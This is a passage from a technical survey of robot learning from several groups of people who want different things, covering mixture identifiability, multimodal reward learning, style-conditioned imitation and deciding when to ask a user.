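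With fewer than five items, the data provide fewer equations than there are unknowns. For n items, each of the two groups has n − 1 unknown rewards, because only differences count, and the first group's share is also unknown. That makes 2n − 1 unknowns, while the data provide one percentage for each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Four items give 6 percentages for 7 unknowns, and five give 10 for 9. Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a unique solution, so Zhang and colleagues checked a five-item example with computer algebra and used it to prove the general result.

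The theorem covers only two groups, and it assumes unlimited data and that people's errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. It still applies when the groups are nearly balanced and nearly opposed, but separating them could then take an enormous number of answers.

### What a ranking adds

A ranking keeps several comparisons by the same person together. If each rater in the table above ranked all three routes, the first population would produce two orders and the second would produce five, so a few dozen anonymous rankings would distinguish the two populations.

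The usual model of rankings with errors is **Plackett-Luce**, which extends the Bradley-Terry model. The rater picks a favourite from all the options, then a favourite from those left, and so on:

P(a, then b, then c) = [e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b) + e^r(c))] × [e^r(b) / (e^r(b) + e^r(c))]

Here r already includes β. With β = 5, a rater in Group 1 gives the order A, C, B about 79% of the time.

Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, studied when a mixture of such groups is identifiable. They proved that rankings of K items, with K at least 6, generically identify M groups if

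M ≤ ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋!

The brackets mean rounding down, and the exclamation mark means factorial. Six items give 2! = 2 groups, eight give 3! = 6, and ten give 4! = 24.

This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Zhao and colleagues also show that four items are enough for two groups, without exceptions. With 2M − 1 items or fewer, however, they show that some mixtures of M groups produce exactly the same rankings as other mixtures. Their example is an earlier analysis that found four voting blocs in an Irish election with five candidates. For four blocs, 2M − 1 is seven, so with only five candidates, a quite different set of blocs might explain the votes equally well.

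Ranking six clips is much more work than choosing between two, but raters may not need to rank them all. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) proves that two groups are identifiable when people rank only their top three from four or more items. Picking only a favorite also suffices if some questions offer two options, some three and some four.

All these results rely on the Plackett-Luce model. A rater who chooses two favourites carefully and ranks the rest at random doesn't follow it, because their errors grow further down the list. A mixture model might then represent one inattentive rater as two groups.

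### Six clips of a banana

*Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) applied the ranking condition to robots and extended it to a robot with a large library of clips, provided each question asks for a ranking of K of them. Each group has a linear reward, and the method estimates the groups' weights and shares together. The designers must choose the number of groups.

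The main test used Bıyık's example of putting a banana on one of three shelves, each with a drawback. The researchers recorded a Fetch robot, which has one arm on a mobile base, doing this in 351 ways, varying the shelf, speed, grip and exact position. They then recruited 13 pairs of people and told them there was no correct shelf.

Each pair of people answered 40 questions online, ranking six clips each time. The computer picked which person answered each question, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the learning method's data did not include who had answered. The method chose 15 of the questions and learned from the answers. For comparison, it also learned from the answers to 15 random questions. The other ten questions tested how well it predicted the answers.

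There are about 2.5 trillion ways to choose six clips from 351, so choosing a good question is a problem in itself. The method picks the question with the largest expected **information gain**:

gain = (uncertainty about the answer) − (average uncertainty if the method knew the true rewards and shares)

A good question is one that the raters would find easy but whose answer the method can't predict. Suppose that two guesses about the raters are equally likely. If both predict a 50–50 split on a question, the answer is hard to predict but doesn't help the method choose between them. If one predicts that 90% of raters will choose A and the other predicts 10%, an answer provides about 0.53 of the 1 bit needed to determine which guess is right.

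The method draws 100 plausible sets of rewards and shares, simulates answers from each, and estimates a question's gain from how much the predictions differ. It searches for a good question by repeatedly swapping one clip for another. It optimizes only the next question, and Myers and colleagues point out that the resulting sequence can be far from the best one.

Predictions improved significantly faster with chosen questions than with random ones, though both methods were about equally good after 15 questions. Choosing the questions reduced the number needed by only about 10%. The reduction was larger, about 35%, in a second study in which 24 people ranked clips of a simulated lunar lander. The goal they were given, either landing softly or staying in the air, changed at random between questions.

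The researchers also checked whether two rewards predicted rankings better than one. The scores below are the average log-probability that each model gave to people's actual rankings, so higher is better:

| | Banana | Lunar lander |
|---|---|---|
| Two rewards | −4.70 | −5.91 |
| One reward | −5.21 | −8.23 |
| Guessing evenly among all 720 orders | −6.58 | −6.58 |

The difference is clear for the lander but not statistically significant for the banana (p = 0.11). The single reward is also a weak baseline. It comes from adding up the features of everyone's first choices and scaling the result to a fixed length, which ignores the rest of each ranking. On the lander it did worse than guessing. The evidence for two rewards is also weaker in the banana study, where people had their own preferences, than in the lander study, where they were told to want different things.

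Neither study tested whether people liked the resulting behaviour. The Fetch robot never acted on the rewards it had learned, and the method was told the correct number of people in advance. In simulation, a wrong number did little harm as long as it was above one. With five groups, assuming seven worked about as well as assuming five, and only assuming a single reward did significantly worse. That test used rankings of six items, too few for the theorem's condition to cover five groups. The method probably still worked because each simulated group's reward had only three weights, whereas the theorem lets every item have its own reward.

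### A hidden variable for each rater

Simple comparisons can reveal much more if the data group together each person's answers. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, describe each rater by a hidden list of numbers, z. One neural network, the encoder, takes several answers from one person and produces a probability distribution over z. A second network takes a state and z and predicts that person's reward. Neither network needs the person's name, age or other details.

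Training maximises this quantity, averaged over raters:

log P(the rater's answers | z) − KL(encoder's distribution of z ‖ standard distribution)

The first part rewards values of z that explain the answers. The second penalises each rater's distribution for moving away from a common starting point, which discourages the encoder from memorising individual raters.

The cup example shows why several answers are useful. Suppose people answer according to their preferences 90% of the time, and 60% belong to Group 1. A new user who chooses A over B has a 93% chance of being in Group 1. If they then choose C over A, the chance drops back to 60%, and the robot should ask again. Poddar and colleagues similarly use the uncertainty in z to choose questions for new users. They then train one policy that takes z as an input, so the robot can adapt to each person without retraining.

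Comparisons depend only on differences in reward, so the model can end up with much larger rewards for one user than for another, which makes it harder to train a shared policy. Poddar and colleagues solve this problem by deriving rewards from a classifier that compares pairs, which keeps all users' rewards within similar bounds. These similar bounds help with training, but they do not show that two users care equally strongly.

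The method improved on earlier methods in tests on three simulated robot environments and two language tasks, with gains of 10–25% on the language tasks. But the penalty can cause a failure called **posterior collapse**, in which the encoder gives everyone nearly the same z and the reward model stops using it.

Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues found this problem when they used the method as a baseline in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026). In one test, one simulated user wanted a robot to open a microwave and another wanted it to move a kettle. The method predicted their choices with an average accuracy of 50.4%. That average barely changed across five training runs, but the accuracy for each user varied enormously. We would expect this pattern if the model learned one task and applied it to both users, because its predictions would then be right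 for one and wrong for the other. These results come from the developers of a competing method, who may have tuned their own more carefully.

### Experts that depend on the clip

*PrefMoE*, which compared its results with the RIME noise filter, also uses several reward models. It has four, called experts, which share the network layers that process the movement over time. A further network looks at a trajectory ξ and decides how much weight each expert gets:

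r(ξ) = g₁(ξ) r₁(ξ) + g₂(ξ) r₂(ξ) + g₃(ξ) r₃(ξ) + g₄(ξ) r₄(ξ)

The weights g add up to 1. During training, a penalty pushes the average weights of the four experts toward being equal, because otherwise a single expert soon gets most of the weight.

The weights depend on the trajectory but not on the rater, so *PrefMoE* still gives each trajectory a single score, even when raters disagree about it. With enough data from the cup example, it would therefore rank the routes by Borda count like any other pooled model. It can learn that smoothness matters more in some clips and speed in others, but not that some people care more about smoothness than others do.

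It is still a better pooled model on most tasks. With one expert, it is identical to an earlier model, PrefMMT. On six simulated locomotion tasks with answers from 100 raters, the average score rose from 77.4 with one expert to 81.6 with two and 84.3 with four. On five manipulation tasks with ten raters, the average success rate rose only from 73.4% to 74.6%, and the single-expert version was better at opening a door and closing a window.

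One test suggests that the gain comes partly from handling disagreement. The researchers kept the number of comparisons constant and varied the number of raters. One expert did about as well as four with ten raters, but fell well behind with 100. In another test, the researchers flipped answers at random. Each additional 10% of flipped answers lowered performance by about 3.4 points with four experts and about 6.8 with one. Random flips don't represent anybody's preferences, so some of the benefit must be general resistance to noise. The extra experts also add parameters, so a single model of the same size would have been a useful comparison.

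All the scores measure success at the benchmark's own task, such as running fast without falling. They support using several experts when designers want one robust objective from raters who disagree, but they don't show that any particular rater would be happier with the robot.

### Anonymous crowds and identified users

Kalra and colleagues want to personalise a robot even when the crowd data are anonymous. Their method, P3L, works in three steps:

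1. A neural network summarises each trajectory as a list of numbers. In the anonymous version, this network trains without using anyone's answers.
2. For every comparison, the method subtracts the losing trajectory's summary from the winner's. It then applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which these differences vary most. It keeps both ends of each direction, so "faster" and "slower" are separate candidates.
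3. A new user answers some comparisons. Each candidate gets a weight according to how well it predicts those answers, and the weighted sum becomes the user's reward.

This method does not get around the limits on anonymous comparisons. It never identifies the groups in the crowd or their sizes, and because of how PCA works, it makes very little use of what the crowd preferred.

If routes A and B have features (1, 0) and (0, 1) for speed and distance, the difference is (1, −1) for a rater who prefers A and (−1, 1) for one who prefers B. Both differences lie on the same line, and PCA finds such lines. Swapping the winner and the loser therefore affects the result only through the average difference, which PCA normally subtracts first. A crowd in which 60% prefer A gives the same direction as one in which 60% prefer B. So the anonymous version mostly learns how the clips differ from one another,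 and the new user's answers determine which of those differences matter.

This works only under the strong assumptions that people's rewards are roughly linear in the network's summaries and that what they care about is among the largest differences between clips. If the robot's speed varies a lot in the clips but its distance from people hardly varies, PCA may drop distance, even if it's what everyone cares about. The designers also have to choose how many directions to keep.

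The researchers tested the method on simulated users who each wanted exactly one thing. In the kitchen tests, the users wanted a robot arm to open a microwave or move a kettle. Harder versions added a light switch and then a burner knob. "With identities" is a version of P3L that knows which answers in the crowd data came from the same rater and uses this to train the summaries:

| Number of tasks | Answers from each new user | Accuracy, anonymous | Accuracy, with identities | Task success, anonymous | Task success, with identities |
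|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 90% | 100% | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 90 | 83% | 84% | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 180 | 72% | 78% | 0.05 | 0.66 |

Accuracy is the share of the new user's other comparisons that the method predicted correctly. A single pooled reward scored between 50% and 55%, so the anonymous version predicted preferences much better. Its task success was far less impressive, and with two tasks its score was only slightly above the pooled reward's 0.27.

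In the three-task row, the two versions predicted preferences almost equally well, but the robot succeeded more than three times as often when the method had information on which answers belonged together. Predicting a choice between two recorded clips only requires ranking them correctly. Training a policy on the reward favors whatever behavior scores highest, so the policy can exploit errors in the reward that the test clips don't reveal.

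The anonymous version did much better on a simpler task, in which a simulated arm reached for one of four targets. It predicted 93.5% of choices correctly and earned a reward of 28.6, compared with 31.7 for the version with identities and 16.7 for the pooled model. It could also adapt to a user whose target nobody in the crowd had wanted, which makes sense because it depends so little on the crowd's preferences.

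People may not be willing to answer 180 questions before a robot can use their kitchen, and real users rarely want just one thing. The gap between the two versions is another reason to store every answer with a code for the rater. The code doesn't have to identify the person, although a long enough series of answers still might.

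## Imitating several styles with one policy

Kalra and colleagues' anonymous method was fairly good at predicting which clip a user would choose, but a robot trained on the same reward failed at most kitchen tasks. Imitation copies what people did without first inferring a reward. The simplest form, behavioural cloning, learns to predict a demonstrator's action from the current state. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes cloning as a dominant way to train robot arms that work from camera images. Cloning has difficulty when people do different things in the same state.

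### Straight into the obstacle

Suppose an obstacle stands directly in front of a robot. Half the demonstrators steer 30 degrees to the left of it and half steer 30 degrees to the right, and all of them get past. The simplest cloned policy outputs a single steering angle, a, and training minimises the average squared error. With left as negative, that error is:

½(a + 30)² + ½(a − 30)² = a² + 900

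The error is lowest at a = 0, so the robot drives straight into the obstacle. Copying the people who went left gives an error of 1,800, which is twice as high. More demonstrations don't help, because the formula already assumes unlimited data. If 60% of people go left, the angle with the lowest error is 6 degrees to the left, and the robot still hits any reasonably wide obstacle.

A robot following one of FLAIR's mixtures can hit an obstacle in the same way, but FLAIR averages policies that are each safe on their own. Here the averaging happens during training, so the robot never learns a safe policy.

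Datres and colleagues tested this on four simulated navigation tasks, two of which had 16 valid routes. The policy received one image at the start and had to output a complete path from it. A network that gave a single answer failed every time on all four tasks, and also on a real surgical robot that could grasp a piece of tissue in two ways.

Averaging does less harm when the robot can correct its course. A robot that drifts slightly left can then copy the demonstrators who went left. On the task with 24 routes past six obstacles, Jia and colleagues found that a single-answer policy with memory succeeded 83% of the time, averaged over six training runs. The spread between runs suggests that five of the policies always succeeded and one always failed, as you might expect when a policy repeats the same path from a fixed start. Sometimes the average is also a good action, such as a medium-firm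 wipe when some demonstrators wipe gently and others firmly.

### Many styles, chosen at random

Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, adapted a method from image generation to represent several styles at once. During training, the method adds random noise to demonstrated sequences of actions, and a network learns to predict the noise. To act, the robot starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time:

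Aₖ₋₁ = α × [Aₖ − γ ε(O, Aₖ, k) + fresh noise]

Aₖ is the action sequence with k denoising steps left, O is what the robot observes, and ε is the network's estimate of the noise. α and γ control the size of each step.

While the action sequence is mostly noise, the network's best estimate still mixes left and right. As the noise decreases, the sequence begins to resemble one group's demonstrations, and later rounds strengthen the resemblance. Different starting noise can therefore lead to different routes. Because the network produces several actions together, the robot is less likely to go left one moment and right the next. In Chi and colleagues' example, a robot had to go around a T-shaped block, on either side, to push it. Their policy used both sides across attempts but kept to one on each attempt, while two earlier methods favoured one side and a third kept switching.

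Later results are less encouraging. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, placed the same kind of block exactly 180 degrees from its target, so turning it clockwise or anticlockwise was equally good. They also paired every training example with its mirror image. Even so, averaged across their ten policies, a policy turned the block in its more common direction 97.6% of the time. Eight of the ten never turned it the other way in 50 attempts. The more common direction varied between policies, so the task itself did not favour either one.

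The researchers also built a reference version directly from the demonstrations, without a trained network, and it produced both directions about equally often. They therefore blame the training, which pairs actions with noise at random. A leftward and a rightward action can look almost the same after the noise, so the network learns only a weak response to the difference. Their remedy matches the actions in each training batch with nearby noise, which requires no style labels. The table shows the share of attempts in the most common style, and the task score (success rate, or for the T-block, how much of the target it covered):

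| Task | Most common style, ordinary | Most common style, matched noise | Task score, ordinary | Task score, matched noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a T-block | 97.6% | 65.0% | 95.2% | 95.4% |
| Stack blocks | 96.7% | 80.0% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Put bread in a basket | 95.6% | 66.7% | 100% | 97.8% |
| Real humanoid, fruit onto a plate | 100% | 50% | 75% | 60% |
| Real humanoid, can into a bin | 100% | 50% | 100% | 90% |

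The humanoid results come from one trained policy per method and at most 20 attempts each, so the drops in success are uncertain. In a simulated task with four styles, matched noise restored a style that the ordinary policy never used, but the robot succeeded in only 40% of attempts at it.

Some diffusion policies keep their variety. Jia and colleagues measured variety on a scale from 0, for always taking the same route, to 1, for taking every route equally often. On their 24-route task, a diffusion policy with memory scored 0.90 and succeeded 93% of the time. It makes sense to count how often a trained policy uses each style.

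A policy can also reproduce every style and still fail at the task. It usually maps noise to actions smoothly, so if some noise leads left and other noise leads right, noise in between may lead straight ahead. To avoid this, the action must change very sharply as the noise changes. On Datres and colleagues' two tasks with 16 routes, policies that generated varied actions found nearly all the routes but succeeded in only 37% to 52% of attempts.

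Good scores on standard benchmarks are weak evidence that a policy can imitate several styles. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) compared popular policies of this kind and found that their success did not come from representing several styles. A simple two-step regression policy did about as well. Datres and colleagues offer a likely reason. They estimated that five standard simulated datasets contain between 1.0 and 1.2 distinct actions for a typical state. For their tissue-grasping data, the estimate was 2.3 when they looked far enough ahead.

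*Energy-Score Stabilized Attentive Mixture-Density Policy* (2026) reports a small real-robot test in which there were several valid paths around an obstacle. Its policy, which predicts a weighted set of likely actions, succeeded about 70% of the time, compared with about 65% for ACT, a common method that predicts actions in short sequences. A diffusion policy did worse, mainly because the robot failed to start moving in 20% of trials.

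A policy that perfectly imitated a varied group of demonstrators would still serve individuals badly. Suppose Group 1 demonstrates only route A for the cup robot and Group 2 only route B. The policy then takes A on 60% of trips and B on 40%, regardless of who ordered the coffee. Group 1 gets an average reward of 0.6 and Group 2 gets 0.4, so the overall average is 0.52. Always taking route A would raise it to 0.6, and always taking route C would raise it to 0.7.

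### Adding a style input

A **style-conditioned policy** takes the style as an extra input, z, so the probability of action a in state s becomes π(a | s, z). If z stands for "left", the robot goes left instead of averaging left and right. Training is straightforward when every demonstration has a style label, but without labels the method must also discover the styles.

InfoGAIL, which Bighashdel and colleagues later found to struggle with overlapping objectives, was an early solution. Li, Song and Ermon (2017), in *InfoGAIL*, draw a random code c before each practice run, such as 1 or 2, and give it to the policy for the whole run. As in GAIL, a classifier rewards actions that look demonstrated. A further network, Q, looks at the robot's behaviour and estimates which code the policy received. The policy earns a bonus when Q is right:

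bonus = average of log Q(c | ξ) + H(c)

H(c) is the uncertainty about the code before anyone sees the behaviour, which is 1 bit for two equally likely codes. The bonus is 0 if Q always gives the correct code a probability of 50%, and about 0.85 bits if Q always gives it 90%. The bonus can be positive only if the policy behaves differently under different codes, and the classifier keeps both behaviours close to the demonstrations.

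The test used a driving simulator and 80 recordings of a person overtaking another car on the left or the right. Q's code matched the correct side for 81.9% of the recorded moments, compared with 55.4% for K-means and 85.8% and 90.8% for two standard classifiers, which learn from labels. Ordinary GAIL, which has no code, overtook on the right and then swerved suddenly to the left, matching many individual moments in the recordings but no complete manoeuvre.

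In a similar test, the two codes came to represent taking a bend in the inside or the outside lane. Setting the code halfway between them produced a path between the two. This is useful on an empty bend, but a halfway setting for overtaking could steer the car into the one in front.

### What the code may pick up

These driving recordings differed in one obvious way, and the researchers set the method to find two equally common styles. Recordings from a home differ in many ways at once, and the bonus increases with any difference Q can detect. Li and colleagues list skill, habits and outside factors among the causes of variation. For the cup robot, the code might separate beginners from experienced users, or people who used a joystick from people who guided the arm by hand. A user who changed the setting might then get a clumsier robot.

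A code can also stand for a part of the task. *Directed-Info GAIL* (2018) describes InfoGAIL's codes as separating demonstrators, but its own related method uses codes to split undivided recordings into sub-tasks. A code for "grasping" helps build a long task but can't record how someone likes their coffee delivered.

The numbering of the codes is also arbitrary, so code 1 may mean left after one training run and right after another. Somebody has to watch the robot run with each code and name what changes. If the designers recorded which controller was used for each demonstration and how much practice the demonstrator had, they can also check whether the code simply tracks one of these.

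The opposite failure is a code that carries no information about style. Many later policies learn z by compressing each demonstration and penalise the amount of information z carries, which is how Poddar and colleagues' method could collapse. Datres and colleagues prove that the upper limit on this information is inversely proportional to the penalty's weight. Distinguishing 16 equally common routes without error takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits, so a heavy enough penalty makes it impossible. Datres and colleagues warn that ACT's default weight of 10 is likely to produce a policy with a single style. This fits the results of Jia and colleagues, whose version of ACT got past the obstacles 85% of the time but scored only 0.22 for variety.

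### Finding "more gently" on a line

Most people would rather ask for a gentler wipe than try out numbered codes. Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues (2026), in *TacStyle*, arrange a robot's styles along a line and use a language model to find the right point. One network turns each demonstration ξ into a single number z, and the policy learns to reproduce the demonstration from the current state and z. For pairs of demonstrations, training also adds this penalty, multiplied by a chosen weight:

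( |zᵢ − zⱼ| − κ d(ξᵢ, ξⱼ) )²

Here d is the average distance between the two trajectories at matching times, and κ is a learned scale factor. If three wipes differ only in height and the heights are evenly spaced, the penalty pushes their z values toward even spacing too. Moving a given distance along the line should then change the behaviour by a predictable amount.

When a user makes a request, the language model receives the two ends of the line, a description of each end and the current value of z. It replies with a new value, which the policy then uses. The researchers instruct the language model to move z by 10–20% of the range for "slightly more" and 30–40% for "much more". Suppose 0 is the firmest wipe, 1 is the gentlest, and the robot is at 0.5. "Slightly more gently" should then give a value between 0.6 and 0.7. Much of the interpretation therefore follows a written rule, which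 a designer can easily inspect and adjust.

The method needs style labels for only two demonstrations, one at each extreme. The usual alternative feeds the words directly to the policy, which then has to learn from labels what each phrase means. Words are also a coarse measure of pressure. In the wiping data, demonstrations at two different heights both had the label "firm".

In simulation, a robot arm wiped a table with a cloth, and the height of the arm determined the pressure. The researchers used 30 demonstrations at five heights and tested seven target styles, including some between the demonstrated ones. A real robot arm and a person folded a T-shirt together. For this task, the researchers used 15 demonstrations at three levels of tightness and tested five target styles.

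TacStyle came closest to the requested style on both tasks. Policies that learned directly from words did about as well when every style in the data was labeled, but much worse when only the extreme styles were labeled. Removing the spacing penalty made little difference to wiping but clearly hurt folding, where the styles differ in more complicated ways.

The advantage was clearest with repeated requests. Starting from the tightest fold, the researchers asked five times for a slightly looser one, and TacStyle loosened the fold step by step. The word-based policies soon settled on one tightness, even when the prompt described the previous fold. They settled on similar folds whether the request was for "looser" or "tighter".

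The demonstrations deliberately varied in only one respect, which favoured placing styles along a single line, but a request such as "firmly but slowly" needs at least two dimensions. The distance d also counts any difference in movement, so in messier data the line could run from beginners to experts instead of from gentle to firm. A second language model wrote the test requests, so the study did not test how well the method handles real users' wording. The study measured error in the arm's position, which is only a stand-in for the pressure a person would care about.

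### Thirty-seven preferences in simulation

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-PeRM*, tested a much wider range of requests. Their benchmark is for vision-language-action models, which take camera images and written instructions and output robot movements. It contains 312 simulated household tasks and 37 single preferences, all stated in words:

- Eight concern motion, such as speeding up or keeping away from the stove.
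- Fourteen concern how the robot carries out a step, such as picking up a mug by its handle.
- Fifteen describe the user, such as a liking for dairy products, and affect which object the robot should choose.

Software generated the demonstrations, and people reviewed them. Fifteen survey participants gave the preferences an average of 8.35 out of 10 for plausibility in a real home.

The benchmark measures task success separately from satisfaction. Satisfaction is 0, ¼, ¾ or 1 for each attempt, and it counts only if the robot completes the task. The table shows the results for π0.5, the strongest of six models before any training on preferences. The "after" columns show a version that the researchers fine-tuned on demonstrations of the preferences, and the last column uses the same tasks and preferences in rooms with an unfamiliar layout:

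| Preference | Success before | Satisfaction before | Success after | Satisfaction after | Satisfaction, new layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 97.5% | 24.4% | 90.0% | 85.4% | 43.4% |
| How to do a step | 100% | 25.0% | 78.9% | 76.7% | 26.9% |
| About the user | 19.1% | 19.1% | 86.7% | 85.2% | 20.6% |

Before fine-tuning, the model nearly always completed tasks with preferences about motion or how to do a step, but it mostly ignored the preferences. It usually failed tasks with preferences about the user, which can change which object the robot should choose. Fine-tuning raised preference satisfaction for all three kinds, but most of the gain disappeared in a new layout. Overall success also fell there, from 85.0% to 37.5%, so the robot often failed the task as well as the preference. Results were also low when both the task and the layout were new.

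With the number of demonstrations fixed, spreading them over more layouts worked better than collecting more in each. Adding demonstrations of the same tasks without a preference also helped, probably because they show which parts of the behaviour belong to the preference. Training on preferences and the original tasks together, rather than one after the other, raised success on tasks with no stated preference from 52.3% to 91.0%, but lowered success on the motion preferences to 66.9%.

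In another suite, which combines preferences, the robot learned two preferences separately and then satisfied both together in only 25.0% of attempts. It did worse in the reverse case, where it learned one preference alone and then both combined, and never satisfied the second on its own.

The conflict suite gives the robot requests that it cannot fully satisfy. When two preferences conflict, the score counts whichever one the robot satisfied better. Even with this generous rule, satisfaction fell from 63.4% for separate requests to 47.8% for conflicting ones. When a preference conflicted with the task itself, the robot followed the task in 33.3% of attempts, the preference in 29.2%, and neither in 37.5%.

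None of these scores measures whether the robot noticed the conflict. Li and colleagues say that the benchmark does not test this, or when a robot should ask for guidance. It also gives no credit for stopping to ask, and it contains no preferences that the robot must infer from a person's past behaviour. If two people who share a kitchen make conflicting requests, the benchmark counts satisfying either one as success and does not specify whose request the robot should follow.

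### Copying behaviour or inferring a reward

Cloning needs recorded states and actions, with enough examples of each style. Designers do not have to choose reward features or model people's mistakes, and the robot does not have to practise. Reward inference needs some model of how people choose, and most methods also need a simulator or practice time to work out what behaviour a candidate reward would produce, but it can learn from raters who have never operated the robot. Like cloning, GAIL and InfoGAIL aim to produce a policy rather than a reusable reward, but they train it in a simulator.

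Practice matters because cloning errors can accumulate. A small mistake takes the robot to a state that nobody demonstrated, where its next action is likely to be worse. If each step has a 1% chance of an unrecoverable mistake, the robot completes 100 steps only 37% of the time. Li and colleagues compared several methods in a driving simulator, giving each the same 20 demonstrations. The cloned policy drove an average distance of 702, GAIL drove 914, and the human drove 1,204. Their own method, InfoGAIL, reached 1,227 with several improvements, but one of these was an extra reward for speed that the researchers wrote by hand.

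The methods also respond differently when something in the room moves. A reward for distance still applies after the seated person changes places, but a cloned policy must have learned from varied layouts that the person's position matters. The LIBERO-PeRM results suggest that the layouts need to vary a lot. That benchmark didn't include a reward-learning method, so it doesn't show whether inferring rewards would have worked better. Learned rewards can also fail to transfer. Bobu and colleagues' robot learned to avoid a laptop when people were protecting their own bodies, and that reward would send it the wrong way if the laptop moved.

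When cloning goes wrong, the robot tends to copy people's mistakes or blend their actions. In the robomimic tests, for instance, plain cloning performed worse when inexperienced operators' data was added to the experts'. A mistaken reward can produce behaviour that nobody demonstrated, because the robot searches for whatever scores highest. Designers may find such behaviour harder to anticipate than cloning's failures, but they can examine the reward, change a weight or add a rule, such as one against spilling.

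A style-conditioned policy also doesn't estimate how much each person cares which style it uses. The cup robot could take route A or B on request, but its policy wouldn't indicate that A is worth 0 to Group 2 or that both groups would accept C. This hardly matters when the user has named a style, but otherwise the robot needs some idea of how bad a wrong guess would be to decide whether to go ahead or ask.

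## Acting while unsure what a user wants

A robot with a family of objectives can estimate how bad a wrong guess about a user's group would be, because it can score every route under every group's reward. It still has to work out which group a new user probably belongs to, and whether that guess is reliable enough to act on.

### Placing a new user

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues use Bayes' rule to estimate which group a new user belongs to. The calculation is the same as for memberships in EM, except that the groups' shares and weights stay fixed. Each group's share serves as the prior probability that the user belongs to it, and the evidence can be a demonstration, an answer or anything else whose probability depends on the group.

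In the cup example, 60% of earlier users belonged to Group 1, so a new user starts with a probability of 0.6. The robot shows the user routes A and B and asks which is better. Suppose people give the answer that matches their group 80% of the time. If the user picks B, the probability of Group 1 becomes:

0.6 × 0.2 / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.27

A second answer for B lowers the probability of Group 1 to 0.09. The arithmetic is easier with odds, which start at 1.5 to 1 for Group 1. Each answer for B divides them by four, and each answer for A multiplies them by four.

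The robot should give the second answer full weight only if the two answers' errors are independent. A user who misjudged the distance in a clip will probably misjudge it again, so asking the same question twice makes the robot more confident than it should be. The probability also depends on the prior. If 90% of earlier users had belonged to Group 1, the same two answers would leave it at 0.36.

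### Acting on an average of the rewards

If p is the probability of Group 1, route A has an expected reward of p, route B has 1 − p, and route C has 0.7:

| Probability of Group 1 | Route A | Route B | Route C | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (no answers) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.70 | C |
| 0.27 (one answer for B) | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.70 | B |
| 0.09 (two answers for B) | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.70 | B |

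The robot hedges with route C while it is unsure and switches to B once p falls below 0.3.

A real task has far too many possible policies to list in a table. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues show that the robot can find the best one by solving a single ordinary planning problem. Let f(s,a) be the weighted fraction of time that a policy spends taking action a in state s. The policy's value under group k's reward is the sum of f(s,a) rₖ(s,a) over all states and actions. Its expected value, with Pₖ as the probability of group k, is therefore:

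Σₖ Pₖ Σ f(s,a) rₖ(s,a) = Σ f(s,a) [Σₖ Pₖ rₖ(s,a)]

The expression in square brackets is a **merged reward**, the average of the groups' rewards weighted by their probabilities. The policy that scores highest on the merged reward also has the highest expected value for the user.

Averaging scores is much safer than averaging movements. If a laptop lies between two safe paths, averaging the paths can send the robot into it. Hitting the laptop scores badly under both groups' rewards, and so under their average.

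The scores have to be on a common scale. If Group 2's weights came out four times too large because its demonstrators were more consistent, the merged reward at p = 0.6 would be 0.6 for A, 1.6 for B and 1.54 for C, so the robot would take route B for someone who probably wants speed.

With correctly scaled rewards, the argument holds as long as the robot can't learn anything more about the user. The robot then has to commit to one policy, and none has a higher expected value than the one that maximizes the merged reward. But the calculation leaves out policies in which the robot first learns more about the user and then acts on it. Asking a question only causes a delay under either group's reward, so a robot that plans with the merged reward alone never asks. It gets 0.7 at p = 0.6, while a robot that knew the user's group would get 1.

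### What a question is worth

Suppose the robot can ask a question whose answer always reveals the user's group, and the interruption lowers the user's reward by 0.1. Asking is then worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, whatever the robot believed. Going ahead without asking is worth the largest of p, 1 − p and 0.7, so the robot should ask while p lies between 0.1 and 0.9. After one answer for B, it should still ask, because going ahead is worth only 0.73. After two, it should take route B, which is worth 0.91.

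If the question subtracts 0.4 from the value of the outcome, asking is worth only 0.6, and route C is always better. In general, this robot should ask only if the question subtracts at most 0.3, the difference in value between a perfect route and the compromise. A good compromise makes questions less valuable. Without route C, the answer would be worth up to 0.5.

That calculation covers a single trip. If the user will want the same thing tomorrow, the answer gains 0.3 on each trip, so by the second trip the total gain of 0.6 exceeds even a 0.4 penalty for asking.

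Unreliable answers are worth less. At p = 0.6, a robot that asks one question with 80% reliability and follows the answer has an expected value of 0.8. A penalty of 0.1 for asking lowers this to 0.7, the same as route C. If the robot can ask again after an answer for B, the expected value rises to 0.704. A robot that considers only one question at a time can therefore miss a sequence of questions that is worth asking.

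### A robot that waits

People also reveal what they want by how they move, and a robot that waits can learn from this without asking. In *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues (2014) planned for a hidden user type in two factory-style tasks. In the first, a person places screws in three positions and a robot drills them. Eighteen people swapped roles with the robot to show when they wanted it to drill, and each gave three demonstrations.

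The researchers used a version of EM to group the demonstrations by which action tended to follow which, and chose the number of groups with the Bayesian information criterion. They found two types of people: "safe" people, who wanted the robot to wait until all the screws were in place before drilling, and "efficient" people, who wanted it to drill each screw immediately. They then left out one participant at a time, learned the types from the other 17, and assigned the remaining person to a type. These assignments matched an expert's hand labels 96.5% of the time on average. The researchers attribute this to a clear separation between the types, so the result doesn't show how well the method would sort people who want more similar things.

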